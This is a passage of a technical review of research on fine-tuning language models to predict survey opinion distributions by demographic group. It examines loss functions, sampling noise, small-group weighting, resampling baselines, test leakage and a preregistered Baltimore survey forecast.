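The first term on the right measures how far the prediction is from the average answer, and the model can reduce it to zero without using the label. The model needs the label only for the second term, which measures how much the groups differ. This second term is about 0.074 nats for the older and younger people in the newspaper example, compared with a loss of 0.456 for the back-to-front prediction for older people alone. When groups differ only moderately, most of the possible improvement comes from predicting the average answer correctly.

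A model that always predicts the average should also do better than one that makes a specific prediction for the wrong country. The trained model's score with a wrong country is therefore probably lower than a model could achieve with no country in the prompt, so the table may overstate how much the country label helps.

Giving the models the wrong country lowered the trained models' scores by an average of 0.027, or about 3%, and the untrained models' by 0.005, or about 1%, according to the table in Cao and colleagues' paper. The paper reports average drops of 16.7% and 3.7%, which the table doesn't support. Those figures look more like the totals for all seven models, which are 0.187 and 0.036. The trained models are still more sensitive to the country, but the effect is much smaller than the published percentages imply.

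### Predictions vary too little between countries

For every model Cao and colleagues tested, trained or not, the predictions varied less across countries than the real answers did. They measured this for the two Llama3-8B models by comparing different countries' response distributions on the same political question, first in the survey and then in the predictions.

Before training, the base model gave nearly the same prediction for every country, and training made its predictions slightly more varied. The instruction-tuned model's predictions varied more at first but became less varied with training, and the two models ended at a similar level. More varied predictions weren't consistently more accurate. A model can vary its predictions a lot and still get the direction of the differences wrong, so the wrong-country test is better evidence that training taught the models something about countries.

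One would expect a model trained with KL divergence to predict too little variation between countries when it is uncertain. If several distributions could fit a country, a compromise between them has the lowest expected loss. This is sensible for each country separately, but researchers who use the predictions to compare countries will find them more alike than they are.

*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* tries to improve the predicted differences between groups directly. The premise is that a model may be wrong about how many people like sports cars but may well predict correctly that younger people like them more than middle-aged people do. After ordinary training on response shares, a second stage takes pairs of groups that differ in one trait and estimates how the scores at each percentile shift from one group to the other, using all the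 available examples of that change. It then applies the shift to the model's prediction for the first group and trains the model to match the result when predicting the second.

In the unseen African countries, this second stage reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence on Cao and colleagues' training questions from 0.142 to 0.133 for Llama3-8B, from 0.219 to 0.208 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.179 to 0.169 for Qwen3-32B. These gains are small compared with those of the first stage, which had reduced Llama3-8B's divergence from 0.232 to 0.142. The second stage helped all three models more on new questions in the training countries, so the improvement may not come mainly from better knowledge of how countries differ.

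### Correlations between answers

Williams and colleagues compared a prompted phi-3 with OpinionGPT, the model trained on Reddit posts, and neither came close to reproducing the human correlations between questions. For each of ten groups, including men, Germans and conservatives, they calculated the average answer to each of the 175 questions with ordered options. They then measured, for every pair of questions, whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. This gives 15,225 correlations for the real answers and as many for each model. A model's final score is the correlation between its set and the human set.

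The prompted phi-3 scored 0.158 and OpinionGPT 0.090. Randomly shuffling the groups' averages gave a score of about zero, and comparing two random halves of the real respondents gave 0.999. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 topics, the prompted model's score rose to 0.240 and OpinionGPT's fell to −0.018.

The score of 0.999 shows that the survey has plenty of respondents, but not that ten groups are enough. Both halves contain the same ten groups, and with so few groups, some pairs of questions will correlate by chance. A model that failed to reproduce these chance correlations would score lower, but that alone is unlikely to explain scores this low.

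Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT did worse because it uses a separate set of LoRA weights for each group, and these sets may diverge. A model trained on SubPOP uses the same weights for all groups, as the prompted phi-3 does, so it might preserve the relationships between groups better, but nobody has run this test on such a model.

These correlations are also between group averages, not individuals' answers. States with higher average support for one policy may also have higher support for another, even if few people support both. Williams and colleagues propose simulating respondents who complete the whole questionnaire, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones.

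### Combinations of traits

Pollsters often want figures for a combination of traits, such as young people in cities. Shares for single traits don't determine these figures. For example, a population could be split equally among young urban, young rural, old urban and old rural people, with half of each single-trait group supporting a policy. Support could be 50% in all four combinations, or it could be 90% among young urban and old rural people and 10% in the other two. Both cases produce the same single-trait training pairs.

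A model trained on single traits must therefore get the difference from elsewhere, such as its earlier training text, or add up the effects of the separate traits. *Distribution Shift Alignment* explicitly makes a similar assumption. Its training data describes people by five or six traits at once, but the second stage assumes that changing one trait has the same effect whatever the others are. If moving from the country to the city makes young people more supportive and older people less supportive, the method will average the two effects and get both wrong. The paper calls the assumption behind its proof strong.

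Suh and colleagues list combinations of traits as a question their work leaves open. *PHORECAST* (2025), a dataset of responses to public health messages, provides a little evidence. Training a Llama model on it raised accuracy for women aged 25 to 34, a combination kept out of training, from 56.2% to 72.9%. But this is accuracy on individual answers, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within two points, so always guessing the middle of a five-point scale would score 100%. The model also may not have learned anything specific to young women. It could have improved by learning how people in general respond to such messages.

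### Do demographic labels describe people well enough?

*MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang, 2026) argues against predicting opinions from demographic labels, on the grounds that traits such as age and education are poor proxies for the social context in which people form opinions. Two people of the same age and schooling may belong to different communities and follow different conversations, and demographic labels don't capture these differences.

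To test predictions in a richer setting, researchers collected 1,959 polls from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, then doubled the number by translating each one. The prompt describes the platform and the topic. They compared three models trained on SubPOP with general instruction-tuned models from the same families. The score is one minus the Wasserstein distance, so higher is better, and predicting equal shares for every option scores 0.701.

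| Model family | General instruction-tuned model | Model trained on SubPOP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.844 | 0.805 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.782 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that survey training makes models worse at predicting opinion on social media. However, their prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a distribution written in JSON, a structured text format. The SubPOP models were base models fine-tuned only to assign probabilities to answer letters, while the general models had been trained to follow instructions. To show the effect of the survey data, the comparison would need to include the base models without SubPOP training, or use the probabilities that the models assign to answer letters.

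The result also provides little evidence about demographic labels, because the polls measure the opinions of whoever chose to vote. The descriptions that helped the models even contain demographic information. The prompt for one Reddit poll includes the percentages of the platform's users who are in the United States (58%) and who are college-educated (46%).

A group prediction also doesn't assume that everyone with the same label thinks alike. If people over 65 belong to many different communities, their response distribution already reflects that. Pollsters use these groups because they can measure them and because their clients want results broken down by age, party or region. But if opinions vary widely within groups and only slightly between them, the differences a pollster wants to find may be smaller than the model's error.

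## What do small, noisy samples do to training and scoring?

Survey figures contain sampling error. Suppose exactly half of a group would answer yes to a question, and a pollster asks n randomly chosen members. The share who say yes has a standard deviation of √(0.25/n), and its average distance from the true 50% is about 0.8 times that. With 50 respondents, the average error is 0.056, or nearly six percentage points. With 2,500, it is 0.008. On a yes-or-no question, this average error is also the expected Wasserstein distance between the survey's answer distribution and the group's true one.

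KL divergence has an equally simple rule. If h is the true response distribution over K options and ĥ is the sample's, the divergence is approximately half the sum of the squared errors, each divided by the true share. Each squared error averages hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)/n, so

E[KL(ĥ ‖ h)] ≈ ½ Σ (1 − hᵢ)/n = (K − 1)/(2n)

With five options and 50 respondents, this is 0.04 nats. With four options it is 0.03, about the same as the KL divergence of the newspaper prediction that swaps "a great deal" and "a fair amount". A model that predicted the group's true opinions perfectly would still have an average loss of this size, so training loss may stop falling above zero only because the samples are small.

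### Uneven weights make a sample less precise

Both rules assume that every respondent counts equally. With survey weights wᵢ, the variance of a share becomes h(1 − h) · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². This equals the variance for an unweighted sample of size

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

which survey statisticians call the effective sample size. In the earlier example of ten older people, six graduates have a weight of 0.5 and four non-graduates a weight of 1.75. The weights add up to 10 and their squares to 13.75, so the ten people are worth 7.3 equally weighted ones. The formula treats the weights as unrelated to the answers, so it's only an approximation.

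Unweighted shares avoid this loss of precision but describe the sample instead of the population. Suh and colleagues use the weights, as do Williams and colleagues, while Skobelev and colleagues use unweighted counts.

### Noise and the training loss

Sampling noise in the survey shares makes individual training steps more erratic but doesn't bias them, provided the shares are right on average. This is because the cross-entropy loss, −Σ ĥᵢ ln mᵢ, is linear in the shares ĥᵢ, so the loss and its gradient, mᵢ − ĥᵢ, are also right on average. KL divergence has the same gradient.

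The Wasserstein distance lacks this property. On a yes-or-no question it is |m − ĥ|, the absolute difference between the predicted and sample shares of yes answers. Its average is lowest when m is the median of the sample shares, which can differ from their mean. If 60% of a group would say yes and each training example is one person's answer, the expected loss is 0.6(1 − m) + 0.4m, or 0.6 − 0.2m. This is lowest at m = 1, so the model learns to predict that everyone says yes.

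*The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) proves that this bias can occur at any sample size. For every sample size n, there are yes-or-no distributions for which the average sample gradient is off by at least 2/e² (about 0.27) when the true gradient has size 1. For some divided groups, the best prediction under the sample loss is that everyone agrees. These are worst cases. The median and mean of the sample shares are almost equal for a group of 1,700, so the bias matters mainly for small groups and rare answers.

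As an alternative, Bellemare and colleagues propose the Cramér distance, which adds up the squared differences between the running totals instead of the absolute differences. For the reversed newspaper prediction, the differences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.34. This distance still takes the order of the options into account. Its gradient is unbiased because, when the square is expanded, the only term that contains both the prediction and the sample is linear in the sample. In a test where a network predicted the year of a song, from 1922 to 2011, training on the Cramér distance gave the lowest error, even when error was measured by the Wasserstein distance. The experiments that compared losses on survey data didn't include the Cramér distance, although it seems well suited to ordered answer scales.

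The same flaw affects scoring. Suppose 3% of a small group would say yes, and a survey reaches 18 members. The chance that none of them says yes is 58%. On average over many such surveys, a correct prediction of 3% has a Wasserstein distance of 0.035 from the survey result, while a wrong prediction of 0% has a distance of 0.030. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (2013) describes the general problem that, with a finite number of observations, the true distribution doesn't always get the best expected Wasserstein score. Scores for small groups can therefore slightly favour overconfident predictions.

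An unbiased gradient is right on average over many independent samples, but Pew surveys a standing panel. If 0.7% of its roughly 10,000 members are Muslim, as in wave 82, then about 70 people supply the Muslim answers to thousands of training questions. If those 70 happen to be more liberal than Muslims nationally, the error has the same direction on question after question, and adding questions from the same panel won't remove it.

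### How much should a small group count?

Suh and colleagues suspect that training helped all 22 groups by a similar amount because SubPOP has the same number of examples for each. They didn't test this explanation by trying other weightings.

Weighting groups equally amplifies the noise from small samples. In wave 82, about 1,700 white and 18 Muslim Americans answered. If the two groups held the same opinion, the plain average of their figures would be about as precise as a sample of 71 people, although 1,718 had replied. Weighting each group by its number of respondents would use the answers more efficiently, but Muslims would then contribute only about 1% of the combined figure, and training would do little to teach the model where their opinions differ.

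A compromise is to weight each group by the inverse of its total variance. Suppose the model typically misses a group's true share by ten points, a variance of 0.01. On an evenly split question, sampling adds 0.25/n, which is 0.014 for the Muslim sample and almost nothing for the white one. White respondents would then get about 2.4 times the weight of Muslims, instead of the same weight or 94 times as much.

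Another option is to smooth the figures for small groups before training. Pollsters often do this with multilevel regression and poststratification. The regression estimates opinion for each combination of traits and pulls each estimate towards those for similar people, more strongly where there are fewer respondents. Poststratification then adds up the combinations according to their numbers in the population. In its simplest form, the pull is

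smoothed share = n/(n + k) · group's share + k/(n + k) · average share

where k is the variance of a single answer divided by the variance between groups. If groups typically differ from the average by ten points on an evenly split question, k is 0.25/0.01 = 25. Should 70% of 18 Muslim respondents favour a policy that half of all Americans favour, the smoothed figure is 58%. For 1,700 white respondents, smoothing changes almost nothing.

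Smoothing reduces noise but introduces bias, because it also shrinks real differences between groups. It may add little in training, since the language model uses the same weights for every group and so already does some smoothing. Smoothing the test data is risky because it moves each group's figures closer to the national average, which raises the score of a model that ignores the group label.

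A researcher with enough data can instead test only groups with many respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of four chat models, samples enough people for each combination of question and group, and calculates the human distributions from the full dataset. Skobelev and colleagues require at least 60 respondents. With 60, the average error on an evenly split question is still about five points. Such cutoffs also exclude the small groups for which a pollster might most want a prediction.

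### How to read the resampling baseline

The resampling baseline estimates how much of a test score is due to sampling. Suh and colleagues resample each group's respondents with replacement, keeping the group the same size. They recalculate the weighted response distribution for every question and measure its Wasserstein distance from the original. They then average over the questions, repeat the procedure 1,000 times and report the mean with a 95% interval.

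A perfect predictor should score close to the baseline because a resample differs from the survey about as much as the survey differs from the truth. Suh and colleagues resample people instead of single answers because one unusual respondent affects many questions at once. Resampling people makes the interval wider but barely changes the mean.

Resampling probably understates the noise in very small groups. If 3% of Muslims hold a view but none of the 18 in the sample do, no resample will include that view.

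The simple formula for a yes-or-no question gives values close to the published baselines. Using the group sizes in wave 82, it gives 0.010 for white Americans, 0.083 for Hindus and 0.094 for Muslims. The published baselines on OpinionQA, which combines 14 waves, are 0.012, 0.079 and 0.089.

Two groups have baselines that don't match their listed shares of the wave. Hispanic Americans were 15.2% of the wave, or about 395 people, but their baseline of 0.044 is what the formula gives for about 82. Very uneven weights or smaller Hispanic samples in other waves might explain the difference. Atheists have a baseline of only 0.035, which suggests about 130 respondents, or 5% of the wave, so the 0.6% listed for them in the paper is probably a mistake.

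### How much of the error for Hindus and Muslims is noise?

The Llama-2-7B model trained on SubPOP has a Wasserstein distance of 0.097 for white Americans on OpinionQA, 0.160 for Hindus and 0.159 for Muslims. After subtracting the baselines, the distances are 0.085, 0.081 and 0.070, so the model appears to predict the opinions of the small groups at least as well as those of the large one.

But subtracting the baseline from the score gives only a lower limit for the model's true error, because sampling error and model error partly cancel. The score is the upper limit, because noise in the survey figures can't improve the average score of a fixed prediction. The true error is between 0.085 and 0.097 for white Americans, between 0.081 and 0.160 for Hindus, and between 0.070 and 0.159 for Muslims.

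A reasonable estimate within these limits treats the two errors as independent and roughly normal. Their squares then add up, so

model error ≈ √(score² − baseline²)

The table applies this to four groups, before and after training.

| Group | Baseline | Score, prompted | Score, trained | Estimated model error, prompted | Estimated model error, trained | Reduction in estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
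| White | 0.012 | 0.176 | 0.097 | 0.176 | 0.096 | 45% |
| Jewish | 0.058 | 0.182 | 0.124 | 0.173 | 0.110 | 36% |
| Hindu | 0.079 | 0.211 | 0.160 | 0.196 | 0.139 | 29% |
| Muslim | 0.089 | 0.202 | 0.159 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 27% |

The score for Hindus is 0.063 worse than the score for white Americans, but the model's estimated error is only 0.043 higher. Noise in the test figures explains about a third of the gap in scores for Hindus and a little over 40% for Muslims. The rest appears to come from the model predicting these two groups less well.

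The estimates also suggest that training helped the smallest groups less. Suh and colleagues report that training closed 38–54% of each group's gap to the baseline and call this consistent, but it closed the least for Muslims and Hindus. The table's estimates suggest that the untrained model was almost as accurate for Muslims as for white Americans, but that training reduced the error far more for white Americans.

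The cause could be noise in the training shares. Much of the training may also have moved predictions towards the average American answer, which would help less for groups whose opinions are further from it. To separate the two explanations, someone could train a model on white Americans' response shares, calculated from only 18 randomly chosen white respondents per question. If its predictions for white Americans became as poor as those for Muslims, noise would be the likely explanation.

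Noise also makes improvements hard to see. Suppose a model's true error falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Its measured error would fall by 49% for white Americans but by only 27% for Hindus, because most of what remains for them is sampling error. Studies that average over groups of very different sizes therefore understate differences between good models.

### Training on one answer at a time

A single person's answer is the noisiest possible training target. Skobelev and colleagues trained on millions of such answers and measured variety by collision probability, the chance that two answers match.

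Small samples distort this measure too. The sum of squared sample shares overstates the collision probability by (1 − C)/n on average, where C is the true value. For the newspaper question, C is 0.30, but a sample of 18 would give 0.34 on average, so a perfect model would wrongly appear too varied. Skobelev and colleagues avoid this bias by counting only pairs of different respondents. If mₐ of m people chose answer a, their estimate is Σ mₐ(mₐ − 1) / [m(m − 1)].

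They also show why limited training data can push a model in either direction. Let p be the human distribution, q the distribution of a trained model, and b the difference between the average q over many training runs and p. Then

E[C(q)] − C(p) = (variance of q between runs) + Σ bₐ² + 2 Σ pₐbₐ

The first two terms can't be negative, so they make the answers more concentrated on average. The last term can be positive or negative. Suppose training on the newspaper question produces equal shares of 0.25 on average. The squared differences then add up to 0.05, and the last term is −0.10. If every run gave the same result, the collision probability would be 0.05 too low. But if the runs varied enough for the first term to exceed 0.05, the model's answers would be too concentrated on average.

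Skobelev and colleagues checked this by training 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. In one experiment, the models started from random weights, and their answers were too varied with the least data and too concentrated at most larger sample sizes. In the other, the models started with a preference for common words, and their answers were too concentrated, mainly because of the first two terms. The last term contributed at most 31% of the excess concentration.

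The error in variety is at most √KL(p ‖ q), though this bound is usually loose. The probability that two independently drawn answers match can't differ between p and q by more than the total variation distance between their distributions of answer pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence for pairs. The divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single answers, which gives √KL(p ‖ q).

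The survey experiment used four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters each. Its questions included 376 from the General Social Survey, 53 from the World Values Survey and 44 from the American National Election Studies. A combination of six traits, such as decade, age, sex, race, region and education, defined each group.

With more than about 3,000 training answers, the median ratio of model to human collision probability was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. The General Social Survey test had 18,270 question-group pairs, so 3,000 answers are fewer than one for every six pairs. With so little data, the models must have learned how divided people's answers usually are, rather than how divided each group was on each question. Training on even fewer answers could make the ratio worse. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey started at 0.99, rose to 2.22 early in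 training and then recovered.

The models took much longer to learn the shares themselves than the variety. The median total variation distance fell from 0.32–0.76 before training to 0.06–0.11 after training on all the data (1.5 to 4.7 million answers, depending on the survey). It kept falling almost steadily as the data grew, long after the variety was about right. Before training, Qwen3.5-2B's variety was nearly perfect on the General Social Survey, but its median distance from the human shares was at least 0.32. Even with all the data, how well the shares matched for a particular question and group was only weakly to moderately related to how well the variety matched, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.46.

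All the questions in the test were also in the training data. Skobelev and colleagues split the data by respondent, with 90% for training and 10% for validation, and the human figures in the main test include respondents from both sets. The models could therefore learn some of the sampling noise in the figures used to score them. A distance of 0.06 is close to what sampling error alone would produce in the smallest groups in the test.

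They repeated the test with people whose answers they hadn't used for training or for checking its progress. The median collision ratios were between 1.03 and 1.08, so the predictions had about the right level of variety for new respondents too. The total variation distances were much higher, at 0.19 to 0.28, but this is weak evidence that the predictions were poor. In the World Values Survey, the median pair in this test had only five answers, and on an evenly split yes-or-no question, even a perfect predictor would have an average distance of 0.19 from a sample of five.

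In another experiment, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on solutions to programming problems and measured how similar the programs were in structure. The two Qwen models were initially more varied than human programmers, with median ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, and training raised these to 0.92 and 1.00. So training can correct too much variety as well as too little. None of these experiments tested a survey question missing from the training data, where a model can't have learned how the group divides.

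## How much of the success could be leakage from the test surveys?

A pollster needs a prediction before anyone has collected the answers, but nearly all the scores so far come from surveys whose results were already public when researchers tested the models. Some of the success could therefore be leakage, where information about the test answers reached the model before the test. Leakage makes a score higher than the model would get on a question nobody has answered yet. Other overlaps between training and test data don't inflate the score, but they limit which surveys it applies to. For example, a model that has learned how Pew words its questions may not do as well on another pollster's questions as it does on new ones from Pew.

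A rough calculation shows how much leakage it would take to explain the results. Suppose training taught a model nothing except the answers to a share f of the test questions, which it then predicts as well as the resampling baseline, B. If D₀ is the prompted model's average distance, the trained model's distance is

D = (1 − f) · D₀ + f · B

For Llama-2-7B on OpinionQA, D₀ is 0.173, B is 0.031 and D is 0.106, so f is 0.47. About 230 of the 494 questions would therefore have to leak completely to explain the whole improvement. If only 25 had leaked, the distance on the rest would be 0.110, and training would have reduced the error by 36% instead of 39%. A few overlooked duplicates would thus barely change the result. The serious risk is a leak that affects most of the test, even if it reveals only part of each answer.

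### Results read in pre-training

Pew publishes the main results of its surveys, and news sites repeat them. According to Meta, Llama-2's pre-training data ends in September 2022. All the OpinionQA waves predate that cutoff. The wave on guns dates from 2017, so its figures could have spread for about five years before the cutoff.

Exposure to these results in pre-training would inflate a model's score on old questions. That alone doesn't explain the gain from fine-tuning, because the prompted and fine-tuned versions of a model had the same pre-training. But fine-tuning could teach a model to turn memorized percentages into probabilities for the answer letters, and that part of the gain would disappear on a new survey.

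The General Social Survey provides a partial check. Llama-2's pre-training data ends before NORC finished interviewing people for the 2022 edition, so it can't include the results. Fine-tuning still closed 49% of Llama-2-7B's gap to the resampling baseline on that survey, compared with 47% on OpinionQA. The check is only partial because NORC has asked many of the questions for decades, and the pre-training data may include earlier results. Llama-3-70B's pre-training data runs to December 2023, so it could include results from both surveys, and some of the model's lead over the smaller models could come from memorizing them.

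The World Values Survey allows a different check, because a model that has memorized Nigeria's figures can use them only if the prompt names Nigeria. When Cao and colleagues named the wrong country, the untrained models' scores fell by an average of only 0.005, so these models were hardly using memorized figures for particular countries. After training, the drop was 0.027, which leaves room for some memorization but not much. However, this check would not detect a memorized average across all countries.

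Few researchers have looked for memorised results directly. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which benchmarks models' knowledge of how traits are distributed in a population, checks Llama3-8B and Phi-4 for contamination. It assumes that a model that has memorised a question and its answer will show low entropy, or little uncertainty, on that question and score well. The paper finds no positive correlation between entropy and score, and concludes that there is no evidence of memorisation. But under this assumption memorisation would produce a negative correlation, so the absence of a positive one is little evidence against memorisation.

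*Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a paper on geography, uses a better design. It tests for memorisation with a quiz in which a model has to pick the original text of a location description from a set that also contains altered versions. A matching control quiz uses 200 descriptions that had never been published. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-6 Luna, one of the two closed models tested, picked the original 47.2% of the time in both quizzes, so its score reflects a tendency to pick unaltered text rather than memorisation. The other model, Jev-1.14, scored 38.5% on published descriptions and 31.0% on the control, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

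The same quiz would work for polls. Each item would give the model a survey question with four sets of percentages, one real and three altered. The control questions would come from a poll published after the model's training data ends. Nobody appears to have published such a test. With 200 test questions and 200 control questions, it would miss weak memorization, because the model's accuracy on the two groups would have to differ by nine or ten percentage points to stand out from chance.

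A simpler approach is to pick a survey the model can't have seen. *Survey Response Generation* added reported votes in Germany's 2025 federal election because two of its other datasets might have leaked into the models' training data. The Llama 3 models and the training data for OLMo, another model family, came out before the fieldwork began. The models therefore can't have memorized the results, but they could have memorized the many earlier polls on how Germans intended to vote.

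### Questions that pollsters repeat

Pollsters repeat questions to track changes in opinion, and the answers usually change slowly. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna and colleagues examined 44 questions that appeared in both the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of Baltimore City and Baltimore County. Ranking the questions by average answer gave almost the same order in both years, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A model trained on last year's answers to a repeated question can largely reuse them, which inflates its score on this year's answers.

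SubPOP and OpinionQA may share some trend questions. For example, OpinionQA includes Pew's 2018 wave on gender and leadership, and SubPOP includes Pew's 2023 wave on the same topic.

Suh and colleagues looked for repeated questions by computing the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every SubPOP training question and every OpinionQA question, about 1.6 million pairs. Cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), is 1 when the two embeddings u and v point in the same direction. After reading pairs that scored between 0.8 and 1, they chose a threshold of 0.87, which flagged every pair they considered identical in meaning but also some pairs that only look alike. They presumably did this to remove the flagged questions, but they don't state that they removed them.

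The threshold should catch a question that Pew repeated with small changes in wording. It would miss a repeat with a similarity below 0.8, because nobody read those pairs. It also isn't designed to catch different questions about the same attitude. For example, answers about confidence in scientists are highly informative about answers on trust in medical researchers, even if the two questions share little wording. A pollster can legitimately train on such questions, since the old results are available to anyone. They limit how widely the result applies rather than inflating it, because the model may do well only on subjects that earlier polls have covered.

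The few-shot test suggests that exact repeats didn't matter much. Each prompt included the five SubPOP questions most similar to the test question, with the group's real answers. If repeats were common, the prompt would often have contained nearly the right answer. Yet all four models did worse on OpinionQA with these examples than without them. Llama-3-70B, for example, scored 0.166 with them and 0.138 without, where lower is better. This is weak evidence, because the models had to write their predictions in JSON, which may have hurt them.

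The results for individual waves are also reassuring. If the answers to the 2018 questions on gender and leadership had leaked through SubPOP's 2023 wave, training should have helped more than usual on those questions. It reduced the distance by 31% to 39% for the three smaller models, compared with 37% to 40% on OpinionQA as a whole. Predictions for the 2021 Global Attitudes wave did improve more than average, by 43% to 56%. SubPOP includes two successors to that wave, so repeated questions may have helped.

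Cao and colleagues avoided a much larger overlap by leaving the World Values Survey questions out of their GlobalOpinionQA test.

### Batteries that a random split breaks up

Items in the same battery often get similar answers. For example, two of SubPOP's questions ask how well the designers of artificial intelligence take account of the views of Asian adults and of Hispanic adults. The table shows how white respondents answered both.

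| Answer | Views of Asian adults | Views of Hispanic adults |
|---|---|---|
| Very well | 7.8% | 5.0% |
| Somewhat well | 21.6% | 16.0% |
| Not too well | 13.8% | 20.3% |
| Not at all well | 6.9% | 9.0% |
| Not sure | 50.7% | 50.5% |
| Refused | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.045, with "not sure" placed in the middle of the scale and refusals left out. Copying the answers from one item to the other would give about half the average error of the best model trained on SubPOP. This is only one pair, but it shows how much one item can reveal about the rest of its battery.

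With a random split, a test question usually has at least one other item from its battery in the training set. Jo assigned 70% of the OpinionQA questions to training, so for a test question with k other items in its battery, the chance of this is about 1 − 0.3ᵏ. That is 70% for a battery of two and 97% for a battery of four. Jo's average distance of 0.13 on test questions therefore probably understates the error on new topics. It may be a fair estimate for a pollster who has asked half of a battery and wants to predict the other half.

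The other main studies mostly avoid this problem. Suh and colleagues kept whole waves out of training, and Cao and colleagues divided the World Values Survey into consecutive blocks of questions. In a separate experiment, Jo trained on one topic and tested on others, which should also keep most batteries together. Nobody has compared a random split with a split by battery on the same data, so we don't know how much leakage inflates the results.

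### One panel, tested backwards in time

OpinionQA and SubPOP both come from Pew's American Trends Panel, so the same person may have answered questions about guns in 2017 and politics in 2022. Any sampling error in the panel can therefore appear in both the training and the test data. A model that learns this error gets a better score, even though the error makes its predictions about the population less accurate.

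This kind of inflation should be largest for small groups, whose figures contain the most sampling error. The General Social Survey interviews different people, so a model that benefited from the shared panel should close less of the gap for small groups there than on OpinionQA. Llama-2-7B instead closes more of the gap for these groups on the General Social Survey.

| Group | Gap closed, OpinionQA | Gap closed, General Social Survey |
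|---|---|---|
| White | 48% | 48% |
| Jewish | 47% | 54% |
| Hindu | 39% | 50% |
| Muslim | 38% | 48% |

The two surveys ask different questions, so the comparison can't rule out a small effect from the shared panel. But the panel is not the main reason for the good scores on OpinionQA.

Surveys from the same institution also share a style. Pew reuses the same answer scales, and very few people refuse to answer. A model can learn that "Refused" should get about 1%, or how often people choose the last option on a familiar scale, without learning anything about a particular opinion. This knowledge is useful for predicting the next Pew survey, so it doesn't inflate the result, but it does limit how far the result generalizes. The General Social Survey results show that the models learned more than these patterns.

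The timing of the surveys is a bigger limitation, because 12 of OpinionQA's 14 waves are older than all of SubPOP's training data. The other two, from 2021, fall in the middle of the training period, as does the 2022 General Social Survey, since SubPOP continues into 2023.

None of the tests of SubPOP therefore shows whether a model trained on past surveys can predict a later one. Testing a model on surveys older than its training data gives it later polls that no real forecaster would have, which could inflate its score. But the pandemic and the 2020 election changed some opinions, and a model trained on the new opinions will be wrong about the old ones, which lowers its score. Nobody has measured either effect. Suh and colleagues list how opinions change over time as an open question.

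### Predictions registered before the survey

If researchers fix their predictions before the fieldwork begins, the model can't have memorised the results. On July 8, 2026, before that year's wave of the Baltimore Area Survey started, Bafna and colleagues registered the model, prompts, predictions and statistical tests. The survey then collected answers from 1,161 residents.

They simulated individuals instead of predicting group shares directly. For each of the 1,271 people who had answered the 2025 survey, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, received the person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. It then answered the 2026 questions as that person. They weighted the simulated answers to predict the average, the variance and the differences between groups for each of 22 questions.

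Bafna and colleagues also tested two fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, one trained on answers from the 2024 survey and one on answers from 2025. Each version was trained on only 85 respondents' individual answers to about 30 questions, with another 15 respondents used for validation.

The scores are rank correlations across the questions, so they measure how well the model ordered the questions. The "Most similar 2025 question" column shows the score one could get by copying that question's result. The last column compares two random halves of the 2026 respondents to show how reliable the human ranking is.

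| What the model had to rank | Not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned on 2025 | Fine-tuned on 2024 | Most similar 2025 question | Two halves of the respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Variance | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| City and county residents | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
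| Conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Without any survey training, GPT-4.1 ranked the average answers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Copying the answers to a similar question did much worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1's median error was 0.06, and 14 of its 22 predicted averages were within 0.10 of the real ones. With so few questions, though, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

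The 0.71 also reflects the correction of a coding error that had discarded some valid simulated answers to four questions. With the predictions as registered, the correlation was 0.62 for the model without fine-tuning, compared with 0.70 and 0.62 for the fine-tuned ones. Bafna and colleagues fixed the error without generating new answers or using any 2026 data, so the correction seems fair. But the correction determines whether fine-tuning appears to have slightly hurt or slightly helped with the averages.

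Fine-tuning improved the ranking of questions by variance, but only to the level reached by copying the most similar question from 2025. The ranking is also fragile. Among the 12 questions with five-point scales, the correlation for the model without fine-tuning was 0.03.

Despite the good ranking, the predicted response distributions differed from the real ones on nearly every question, with or without fine-tuning. The simulated residents' answers were far too uniform. Asked how often they walk, 85% said a few times a week, compared with 16% of real residents, and all the simulated residents said they never cycle. The simulations also overestimated how much residents know. The model without fine-tuning predicted that 4% would know nothing about Homeland, a Baltimore neighbourhood, but the real figure was 56%.

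The predicted differences between groups usually had the right sign but often the wrong size. For example, the model predicted a gap of 1.31 standard deviations between full-time workers and the unemployed on the likelihood of moving within three years, but the real gap was 0.27. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the gap alone, the model did better than chance only for city and county residents.

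Of the 22 questions, nine had never appeared in the survey, three had appeared with different answer scales, and ten were in the 2024 survey. Excluding those ten raised the correlation for average answers from 0.71 to 0.80, so the repeated questions hadn't inflated it. The model fine-tuned on 2024 data was probably trained on 85 people's answers to those ten questions, yet its ranking of the averages was the least accurate.

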